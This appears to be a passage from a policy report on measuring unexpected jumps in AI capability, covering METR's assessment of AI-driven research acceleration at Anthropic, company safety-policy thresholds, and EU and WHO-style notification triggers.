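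Progress was far less smooth than those two results suggest. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February, no better than its predecessor, and Mythos Preview added 13 points two months later. When the gap between the best score and the forecast is measured in logits and divided by the forecast's implied pace, the best score was about three months behind in January and two or three months ahead in April. A trigger set at two months ahead could have fired in April even though the forecast, made 14 months earlier, was nearly right.

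The forecast for simple agents was much too low. gu-log lists Opus 4.5 at 76.8% with an agent that had only a command line, which is 23 points above the prediction and about a year ahead of the forecast's pace. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a simple agent, at least 16 months before the team had expected a score of 90%. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus 4.5 ran on a high reasoning setting, while the team's agent was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens and used no extra computation for reasoning.

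Better agent software added 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about 4 for Opus 4.5, probably because newer models could do much of what the specialized software had done for older ones. For a regulator, this changes who can use a capability more than it changes the best result available, since people no longer need much expertise to get close to that result. The change would have appeared as a large jump against a baseline measured with a simple agent, but as almost no change against one measured with the best agents.

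Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it relied mostly on models from before long reasoning became common. Their forecasts were too low for simple agents and for hacking, but the best software agents' January score was below the forecast. SWE-bench Verified may also overstate newer models' abilities, because METR expects its problems to resemble tasks that developers train on directly.

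The team's central estimate for RE-Bench was that agents would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval was so wide that hardly any result could have contradicted the forecast, and a trigger that required a result outside it would miss almost any jump.

### Large jumps in the history of technology

All these forecasts cover a few years of one technology, which is too little to tell how often large jumps occur. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 historical trends and measured their size, as described earlier, in years of progress at the previous rate. It called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large.

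*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Grace judged that only 15 of them clearly broke with the past trend, and ten of those 15 were large. The other 48 departed from trends that were too short, sparse or noisy for a confident verdict. Estimates of book production, for example, were a century apart, so it was unremarkable for one of them to be a hundred years ahead. A rule that reported every departure of at least ten years would have produced about three doubtful cases for each clear one.

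Nuclear weapons are one of the clear cases. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles high, while the previous record Grace could find was about one mile.

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, clear jump. Such jumps occurred an average of 0.001 times per trend per year and made up 1.4% of new data points. For the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's index over 21 months, the rate per data point implies about a 17% chance of at least one large jump, while the rate per year implies about 0.2%. Neither rate is obviously the right one to use, because AI developers set new records every few weeks or months, whereas many of the historical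 records were decades apart.

The way cases were selected probably makes large jumps look too common. AI Impacts was searching for them and, according to Discover, offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Grace therefore treats the 32% as at best an upper bound for an arbitrary trend. Some of the trends also overlap, and four of the ten large events came from three measures of Atlantic crossing speed. Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. The most noticeable departure in computer chess was four years, in 2008.

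Years of progress are also a poor unit for comparing AI with slower technologies. If METR's horizons double every 207 days, they double 17.6 times in ten years. A model following a one-hour model would therefore need a horizon of about 200,000 hours, or a century of full-time work, to count as even a moderate jump. Mythos Preview was 14 months ahead on the slowest line, which is far short of that, yet governments had good reason to want early notice of it. The historical rates are therefore of very little use for estimating how often a trigger set at six or twelve months would fire.

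The study is more useful for showing where jumps come from. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ships. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count toward the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole distance. Grace points out that people tracking rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump when intercontinental missiles arrived. AISI's cyber ranges also have a threshold if an attack counts only when the model finishes it. AISI therefore records how many steps each model completes, which can show progress before the first full success.

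Grace also found that sharp changes in the rate of progress often accompanied jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a company's report of a large jump is an early sign that its next models may improve faster than the old trend.

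## A trend break examined with internal company data

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it checked its own records for a change in the rate of progress. METR examined the same question in the autumn, with access to models the public had never seen.

### How Anthropic measured the break

In section 2.3.6 of the model's system card, Anthropic used the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses the same item-response model as the public index and covers about 300 models. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link these benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so values on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

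Anthropic fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

AECI = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T₀)

Here t is the release date and T₀ is the breakpoint. The index rises at rate b before T₀ and at rate b + c afterwards, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. A ratio of 2 means the company makes as much progress in one year after the breakpoint as it made in two years before it. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

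It also refitted the lines to random subsets of the benchmarks, which would show whether a few unusual tests had caused the bend. In a walk-forward check, it recalculated the ratio for earlier dates using only the data available at each date. This shows what an analyst would have concluded at the time, and whether the method would have shown accelerations that later vanished. Neither check can distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace if the bend depends mainly on the newest model.

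The formula can't separate the two either because, unlike Lopez Bernal and colleagues' equation, it has no coefficient for a jump. Anthropic's two lines have to meet, so any jump appears as a steeper slope, and the closer the breakpoint is to the jump, the steeper that slope looks. The table shows this for a trend of 13.6 points a year and a model 5.8 points above it. For simplicity, the second line runs straight from the breakpoint to the new model.

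| Breakpoint before the new model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.9 |
| 3 months | 2.7 |
| 2 months | 3.6 |

One model can therefore produce almost the whole range that Anthropic reported. Ho and colleagues' simulations also produced false accelerations, which is another reason for caution. If a notification trigger uses a slope ratio, the breakpoint, or at least the rule for choosing it, has to be fixed in advance.

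### One model above the line

The values in the table come from a follow-up comparison of Mythos Preview with Anthropic's trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead at 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead.

Other estimates of the jump are similar. Todd estimated six months of progress in two months, which implies a lead of four months over the trend. The title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* implies a lead of more than six. All of these estimates put Mythos Preview well above Anthropic's earlier trend, but none shows whether the pace of progress had changed.

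The Opus 4.7 result seems to support the simplest explanation, that Mythos Preview was an exception and the trend continued. But Mythos Preview is probably a much larger model than Opus 4.7. If a company's smaller models stay on the old line while its largest one is five months ahead of it, the best available capability has still jumped. A rule requiring two consecutive releases above the line would have missed that jump.

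Size alone may not explain the trend break. Forecasting AI Futures quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pretraining, and that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run compute trend, although it could still have been a large increase for Anthropic. The catch-up with competitors that Todd described may also have contributed.

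### Whether AI caused the jump

Anthropic accepted that the gains were above its earlier trend but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. The cause mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for automated research that refers to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any previous model.

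Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews. The people responsible for the main advances said they had made them without significant help from the older, less capable AI models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information. The dates support part of the claim, since Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely only in late February, so the model can't have done much to speed up its own development. Earlier models could have, and researchers may misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

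The system card also documents examples of Mythos Preview falling short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. These examples are good evidence that the model could not replace them, but they provide little evidence about acceleration, because a model can make researchers faster without being able to replace them. METR later learned from Anthropic's staff that most of the speed-up came from this kind of assistance.

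The card's evidence on automated research also included an internal survey, but such surveys are hard to interpret. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the survey in Anthropic's previous risk report. Earlier METR research had also shown that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. These problems can bias the results in either direction, so the survey can't settle the matter for Anthropic or its critics.

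The best argument for Anthropic's denial is that faster programming speeds up only part of research. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimates that AI had made engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI about 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. If so, AI could account for about a fifth of the extra pace implied by a slope ratio of 1.86, and less at higher ratios. The denial was therefore plausible in April, even though outsiders couldn't check the interviews.

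Estimates of AI's contribution soon rose. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as concise and as good as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output doesn't double the company's rate of progress if experiments still take as long to run.

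### From 1.5 to 1.9

Anthropic updated the ratio in later system cards. The figures for its two cards from autumn 2026 come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.

| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint |
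| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

A jump spread over six months produces a lower slope ratio than the same jump spread over two, so the fall from the April range doesn't mean that Anthropic slowed down. Suppose a one-off gain had moved Anthropic's best models five months ahead of trend in April 2026, and progress had then resumed its old pace. A bent line with its breakpoint in October 2025, fitted to evenly spaced models over the following year, would have a slope ratio of about 1.5.

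The estimate in the Opus 5.5 card was therefore still compatible with a one-off jump. A ratio of 1.9 is harder to explain this way, because the April jump would have had to be almost ten months instead of five. But the lower end of METR's interval is 1.5, so the index alone doesn't quite exclude a jump followed by progress at the old rate.

METR's figure comes from an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period. At 1.9 times the old rate, a company gets about 11 months ahead of its old trend line within a year. The 95% interval corresponds to a lead of 6 to 22 months.

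METR also gave a wider range based on judgment, saying it would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. The statistical interval covers uncertainty in the slope of the index, but not the possibility that the index misrepresents progress. The AECI emphasizes tasks whose results are easy to verify, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and METR saw signs that the AECI had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

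### The causes METR considered

METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Mythos Preview's size could still account for much of its capability, because a company can increase its compute at a steady average rate while using an unusually large amount on one model.

Ruling out faster growth in training compute leaves other possible causes, such as more staff and more compute for experiments. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't determine how much of the gain came from AI.

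METR attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. This partly supports Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because much of the work on that model must have been done around then. AI's contribution grew during 2026.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, with large uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes 80% of the additional 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI's help, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing the full 1.9 to AI overstates its effect, because that figure includes all causes.

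Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using Mythos 5 had reported half that a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them.

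The answers could still be right even if Anthropic isn't making progress 12 times faster. If AI made half of a research project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would be about 1.8 times faster. Making the first half infinitely fast would only double the speed. Any further speedup would have to come from the other half, which might include waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next.

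METR found no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress during the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments. However, it changed its view of individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it reported substantial disagreement within its team. The finding is a reason not to assume that the pace will soon return to the old trend, but it is weak evidence that the pace will keep rising.

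### What unreleased models added

Based on the public models alone, progress could have jumped once with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi considered this a valid reading of the public record, though he doubted it. METR's chart also included internal models, which did not fit this simpler account. Their inclusion also explains why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card.

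The most informative models were those that Anthropic finished well after the jump. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. A model that Anthropic completed six months after Mythos Preview should be about five months ahead of the old trend if the jump was a one-off, but more than ten months ahead if progress had continued at 1.9 times the old rate since the jump. Outsiders without access to such a model have to wait until it, or another of similar ability, is released.

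Looking only at released models can be misleading. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, but the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. An analyst with only the first two scores would have seen a decline. Anthropic disclosed the third score in its August risk report, but that report covered developments only up to 15 July.

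Delaying releases also hides more progress when progress speeds up. If a company keeps every model internal for four months before releasing it, then at the old pace its best internal model is four months of progress ahead of its best public one. At 1.9 times that pace, the gap equals almost eight months of progress at the old pace. A trigger based only on public releases would therefore be furthest behind during the kind of acceleration it is meant to detect.

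Unexpected gains do eventually appear in public data. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above Epoch AI's line for reasoning models. But that line describes the whole industry, so the score can't confirm a slope ratio that compares Anthropic with its own past. To give earlier notice, a trigger has to apply to the best model a company has finished training, whether or not the company plans to release it. The company would need to record when training ended and test the model soon afterwards.

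### What Anthropic withheld

METR had access to benchmark scores for internal models, training compute by field, measures of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and records of which staff contributed to progress. It also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded certain topics.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it, but could not always describe that evidence. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access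 might have reached a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given a similar reason for sharing compute and training data with evaluators instead of the public. Naam considers it irresponsible for a company to predict that AI will double its pace of progress while withholding the strongest evidence.

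McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for the dates and index scores of finished models, which reveal how fast a company is progressing but little about its methods. The public version of METR's report shows internal models on the AECI chart, so outsiders can examine the slope to some extent, but they can't check the mostly internal benchmarks behind it. They have almost no way to check METR's estimate of how much AI contributed. A notification trigger based on the pace of progress would therefore need much less secret evidence than one that applies only when AI is the cause.

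The investigation also showed why a company's own summary isn't enough. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. AI companies don't pay METR for this work, but METR needs their permission to see the data. A legal right of access would put a public evaluator in a stronger position when a company wants to withhold something.

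### OpenAI's index and its real research tasks

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the industry's best models. OpenAI made most of the models behind that trend, so the comparison is largely with its own earlier pace. The increase was far too small to activate a trigger set at twice the previous rate.

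This comparison doesn't prove that AI speeds up research less at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Anthropic's ratio may be higher partly because its earlier growth was unusually slow, and the two companies' figures use different indexes and periods. The comparison would also be unfair if only one company's figures included unreleased models. A regulator would need to apply the same rules to both companies before ranking them by acceleration.

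In September 2026, OpenAI also began reporting how its agents were contributing to research inside the company. In the November update, their success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% to 46%. With a success curve like METR's, that increase would mean the 50% time horizon had grown about three- to sixfold, depending on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that growth would take roughly five to nine months.

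Naam draws a much less impressive conclusion from the same company's data. He finds that AI completes real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He compares these numbers with extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index doubles METR's 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's.

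A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At OpenAI's 16.4 points a year, the rule of thumb gives a doubling every 3.7 months, so real work would lag the extrapolation by about a year and a half. If that lag stayed constant, a jump would still show up against the trend line. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. If so, the index increasingly overstates what AI can do in research, and a trigger based on it could fire on an unexpected gain that has little effect on real work.

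Part of the gap comes from timing the two kinds of task differently. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than the programmers whose times METR uses. Naam accounts for this and notes that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Dividing 33 by ten leaves a factor of about three, or roughly half a year of progress. The timing difference could therefore explain most of the delay at OpenAI, but it can't explain why the gap would be growing.

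The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes on solvable tasks. If 5% of its tasks are impossible, its 80% horizon falls to about 15 minutes. If 15% are impossible, it falls to about 2 minutes, although the agent is as capable as before. Naam tested the effect of his adjustment and says that his overall conclusions hold. Even so, a modest change in the share of impossible tasks from June to October could have hidden a real improvement.

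Researchers may also give AI harder work as it gets better, even when the tasks take no longer. Success rates would then rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI could test this by running its newest agents on a fixed sample of tasks that researchers assigned in June. If success had risen much faster on those tasks than on current ones, the apparent slowdown would come mostly from the change in tasks.

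Naam's evidence counts more against forecasts that AI will soon work alone for months than against METR's finding about Anthropic. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, and the acceleration it described came mainly from AI assisting people. An agent that reliably completes only short tasks can still save many hours for a researcher who divides the work into small steps and checks the results.

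## Rules and policies that refer to a rate of progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety policy that treats a faster pace of AI progress as a warning sign. These clauses govern the companies' own precautions rather than reports to governments, but a trigger for such reports would need to define the same things: the reference period, the measure of progress, the size of the change, whether AI has to be the cause, and how confident the company must be.

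### The three company clauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" that it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations.
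- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or compute, so that continuing the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

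The February 2026 version instead referred to compressing two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Some readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the growth of capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in its April update that it meant capabilities. The July text no longer names calendar years and requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Outsiders can look up what happened between 2018 and 2024, but Anthropic has most of the data needed for that estimate.

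OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last several months. OpenAI gives the example of an improvement like that from o1 to o3 taking four weeks.

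If four weeks is a fifth of the usual time, a generation normally took about 20 weeks. OpenAI announced o3 about 14 weeks after releasing a preview of o1, and released o3 about 31 weeks after that preview. A fifth of the time is about three weeks if measured to the announcement, or about six if measured to the release. The clause also takes effect late. If "several months" means three, a company progressing at five times the old pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before meeting the condition.

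The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a clause on a model that the company has used to accelerate AI development, where progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. The clause gives no dates, measure or number.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | expected rate and fastest sustained rate, both without significant AI help | 2024 | "historical rates" |
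| Measure | aggregate capabilities | time per model generation | AI progress |
| Required acceleration | 2 times | 5 times, for several months | "substantially" faster |
| AI as the cause | plausibly a substantial part | the model causes it | use of the model causes it |
| Confidence that the pace has changed | "observe or expect" | not stated | not stated |

Company policies can therefore treat the same acceleration differently. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is just under Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's. It would probably count as substantial under Google DeepMind's clause, but nobody could prove that from the wording.

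### How Anthropic's threshold became disputed

METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning about this threshold well before the autumn. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

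If the threshold is two years of progress in one year, a company progressing at 1.97 times the baseline rate misses it by only about 11 days of baseline progress. No measure of AI capability is close to that precise. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. Anthropic's public wording was compatible with its central estimate, but it made a result that was too close to call sound like a clear negative.

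METR concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Yet Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These positions are compatible, since an event can be plausible without being likely. However, Anthropic's policy uses the word "plausible" only for the cause of the doubling. The company must "observe or expect" the doubling itself, and the policy doesn't define how probable the doubling must be.

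Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation. In a statement quoted by thezvi, she wrote that, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She was considering evidence up to October, so she could be right even if Anthropic had been right about its July models.

Her conclusion depends on how certain a doubling must be under the rule. METR's 95% interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which implies roughly a 40% chance that the index had been growing at least twice as fast as before. If Anthropic must act unless it can rule out a doubling, it had crossed the threshold. If a doubling must be more likely than not, the company had fallen just short. If the company must be almost certain of a doubling, the central estimate would have to be about 2.5, assuming similar error bars.

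The reference period could also reverse the result. At 1.9 times the rate of about 13.6 points a year in METR's comparison period, Anthropic's index would rise by about 26 points a year. Anthropic's policy allows at least two corrections to the baseline:

| Made-up correction | Baseline, points a year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 1.9 |
| An earlier sustained period without AI help was faster | 16 | 1.6 |
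| AI already made research 10% faster in the reference period | 12.4 | 2.1 |

METR's warning that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow favors the second row. But engineers were already using AI to write code in 2025, so some correction in the other direction may also be appropriate. Anyone applying the clause has to decide when AI's contributions became "significant", and the policy has no test for that.

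The condition about causes was easier to meet in October, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and the condition requires only plausibility. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but could not account for how long it lasted. Anthropic had made a similar distinction in August, when it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. It is unclear whether the clause refers to what starts an acceleration or what sustains it, though the second reading makes more sense for a warning about the future. METR's central estimates imply that AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which would not meet the condition if it required AI alone to double the pace.

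### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic wrote in the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, in the statement relayed by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position relative to its policy. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. On 10 November, it announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met.

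Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". By writing "expect", it accepted Cotra's conclusion without conceding that progress had already doubled.

Including expectations makes sense because a new model's scores reflect research that its developer has already finished, so a company that waits for a clear trend acts late. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the November amendment, it added that this had already happened.

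An expectation without a time limit is hard to check. Suppose a company is progressing at 1.5 times its baseline rate and expects this ratio to rise by 0.1 a month, reaching a doubling in five months. It has met the threshold today if the clause looks ahead six months, but not if it looks ahead three. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. A clause based on expectations should therefore state a horizon and a probability, and require the company to deposit its forecast with an outside body, so that others can check whether it expected a doubling months before it announced one.

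Anthropic's plans for when the threshold is met include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development activity, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with external review. Meeting the threshold does not oblige the company to stop training or notify a government. The policy also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. The public learned of the determination from a document written for investors, and Zinner found no announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.

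### The EU's notice for large training runs

EU law already requires AI developers to notify regulators about some models, but the requirement is based on training compute. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the Act's threshold or the developer knows that it will. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must still notify the Commission.

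It is much easier to know in advance whether a model will cross this threshold than whether Anthropic's clause will apply. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. If the developer has planned a three-month run, it knows before the start that it will cross the threshold, and an inspector can check this against the reservation. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission accordingly expects developers to estimate their compute before the main pretraining run. No record comparable to a chip reservation shows what a company expects its next model to be able to do.

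The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but not whether its abilities will be surprising. If Claude Mythos Preview used about 10²⁷ FLOP, as Greenblatt guessed, it exceeded the threshold a hundredfold, and less remarkable models exceed it too. A developer whose new method needs only a tenth of the usual compute might stay below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model under other criteria, but it would first have to learn about the model some other way.

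The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a capability forecast. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must divide systemic risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must justify it, including its assumptions and uncertainties. They can also draw on forecasts made with other developers.

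Such an estimate records in writing what a company expected, which is necessary for a duty to report surprises. If a company forecast a new tier for 2028 and reached it in early 2027, the Commission could see that it was about a year early. But the Code does not prescribe a trend line or a common method, or define how large a forecasting error must be before the company has to report it. A company could also give a range so wide that almost no result would fall outside it, like the range in Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench.

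### The US–China channel and the health precedent

No known international agreement on AI uses a trend line to define a duty to notify. The United States and China did not settle on a threshold when they agreed to their incident channel in September 2026, and OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits would be fixed levels.

Governments do have long experience with the word "unexpected" in public health. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that could become an international emergency. Officials decide with a procedure in Annex 2, which consists of four questions:

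1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. It must report a few diseases, including smallpox and new subtypes of human influenza, whatever the answers.

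The annex treats an event as unusual or unexpected if, for example, its cause is unknown, the cases are more severe than expected, the disease is unusual for the place, season or population, or the country had previously eliminated the disease. These examples imply a comparison with past experience, but the annex sets no number of cases or statistical margin. Officials may use their own surveillance records to judge what is normal, so two countries can respond differently to the same outbreak.

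Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how consistently countries apply the procedure. They asked the national offices responsible for notifications to assess ten fictitious events, and compared their answers with an expert panel's. About three quarters responded. For the events the panel considered notifiable, typically about four in five offices agreed. For the others, only about half agreed, and the rest would have notified WHO unnecessarily.

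This pattern is tolerable for infectious disease, where a missed outbreak can do far more harm than an unnecessary report. The study tested the whole procedure, so it does not show how much of the disagreement came from the word "unexpected". The authors recommended more guidance, more specific criteria and clearer definitions. The study also used invented cases, which leave out the political pressure on a government that fears travel bans. An AI company or government would face a similar conflict if a report could delay a release or reveal a lead over a rival.

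A published trend baseline could provide a more specific criterion for AI, but the Annex 2 procedure also guards against an official who decides not to report. WHO can receive information from other sources and ask the country to verify it, and the country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. In an AI agreement, a government or evaluator that measured a model far above the trend could have the same right to ask for verification, even if the developer considered the result ordinary.

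## How wide the error bars of a notification trigger should be

A government and a developer that agree on a trend baseline can still differ over how far above it a model must score before anyone has to report the result. A narrow margin will produce a stream of reports about ordinary differences between models, while a wide one lets a developer stay silent about a large jump without breaking the rule. The prediction interval is the natural starting point because it gives the range in which the next result should fall if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

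### The interval for a short trend

In the formula that Penn State teaches, the interval extends this far above and below the line:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here, s is the typical distance of past models from the line, and n is the number of past models. The new model's date is x, the average date of the past models is x̄, and Sxx is the sum of the squared differences between their dates and x̄. The multiplier t depends on the chosen probability and on n − 2. For a 95% interval, t is 2.45 with eight past models and approaches 1.96 as n grows. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's scatter, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope.

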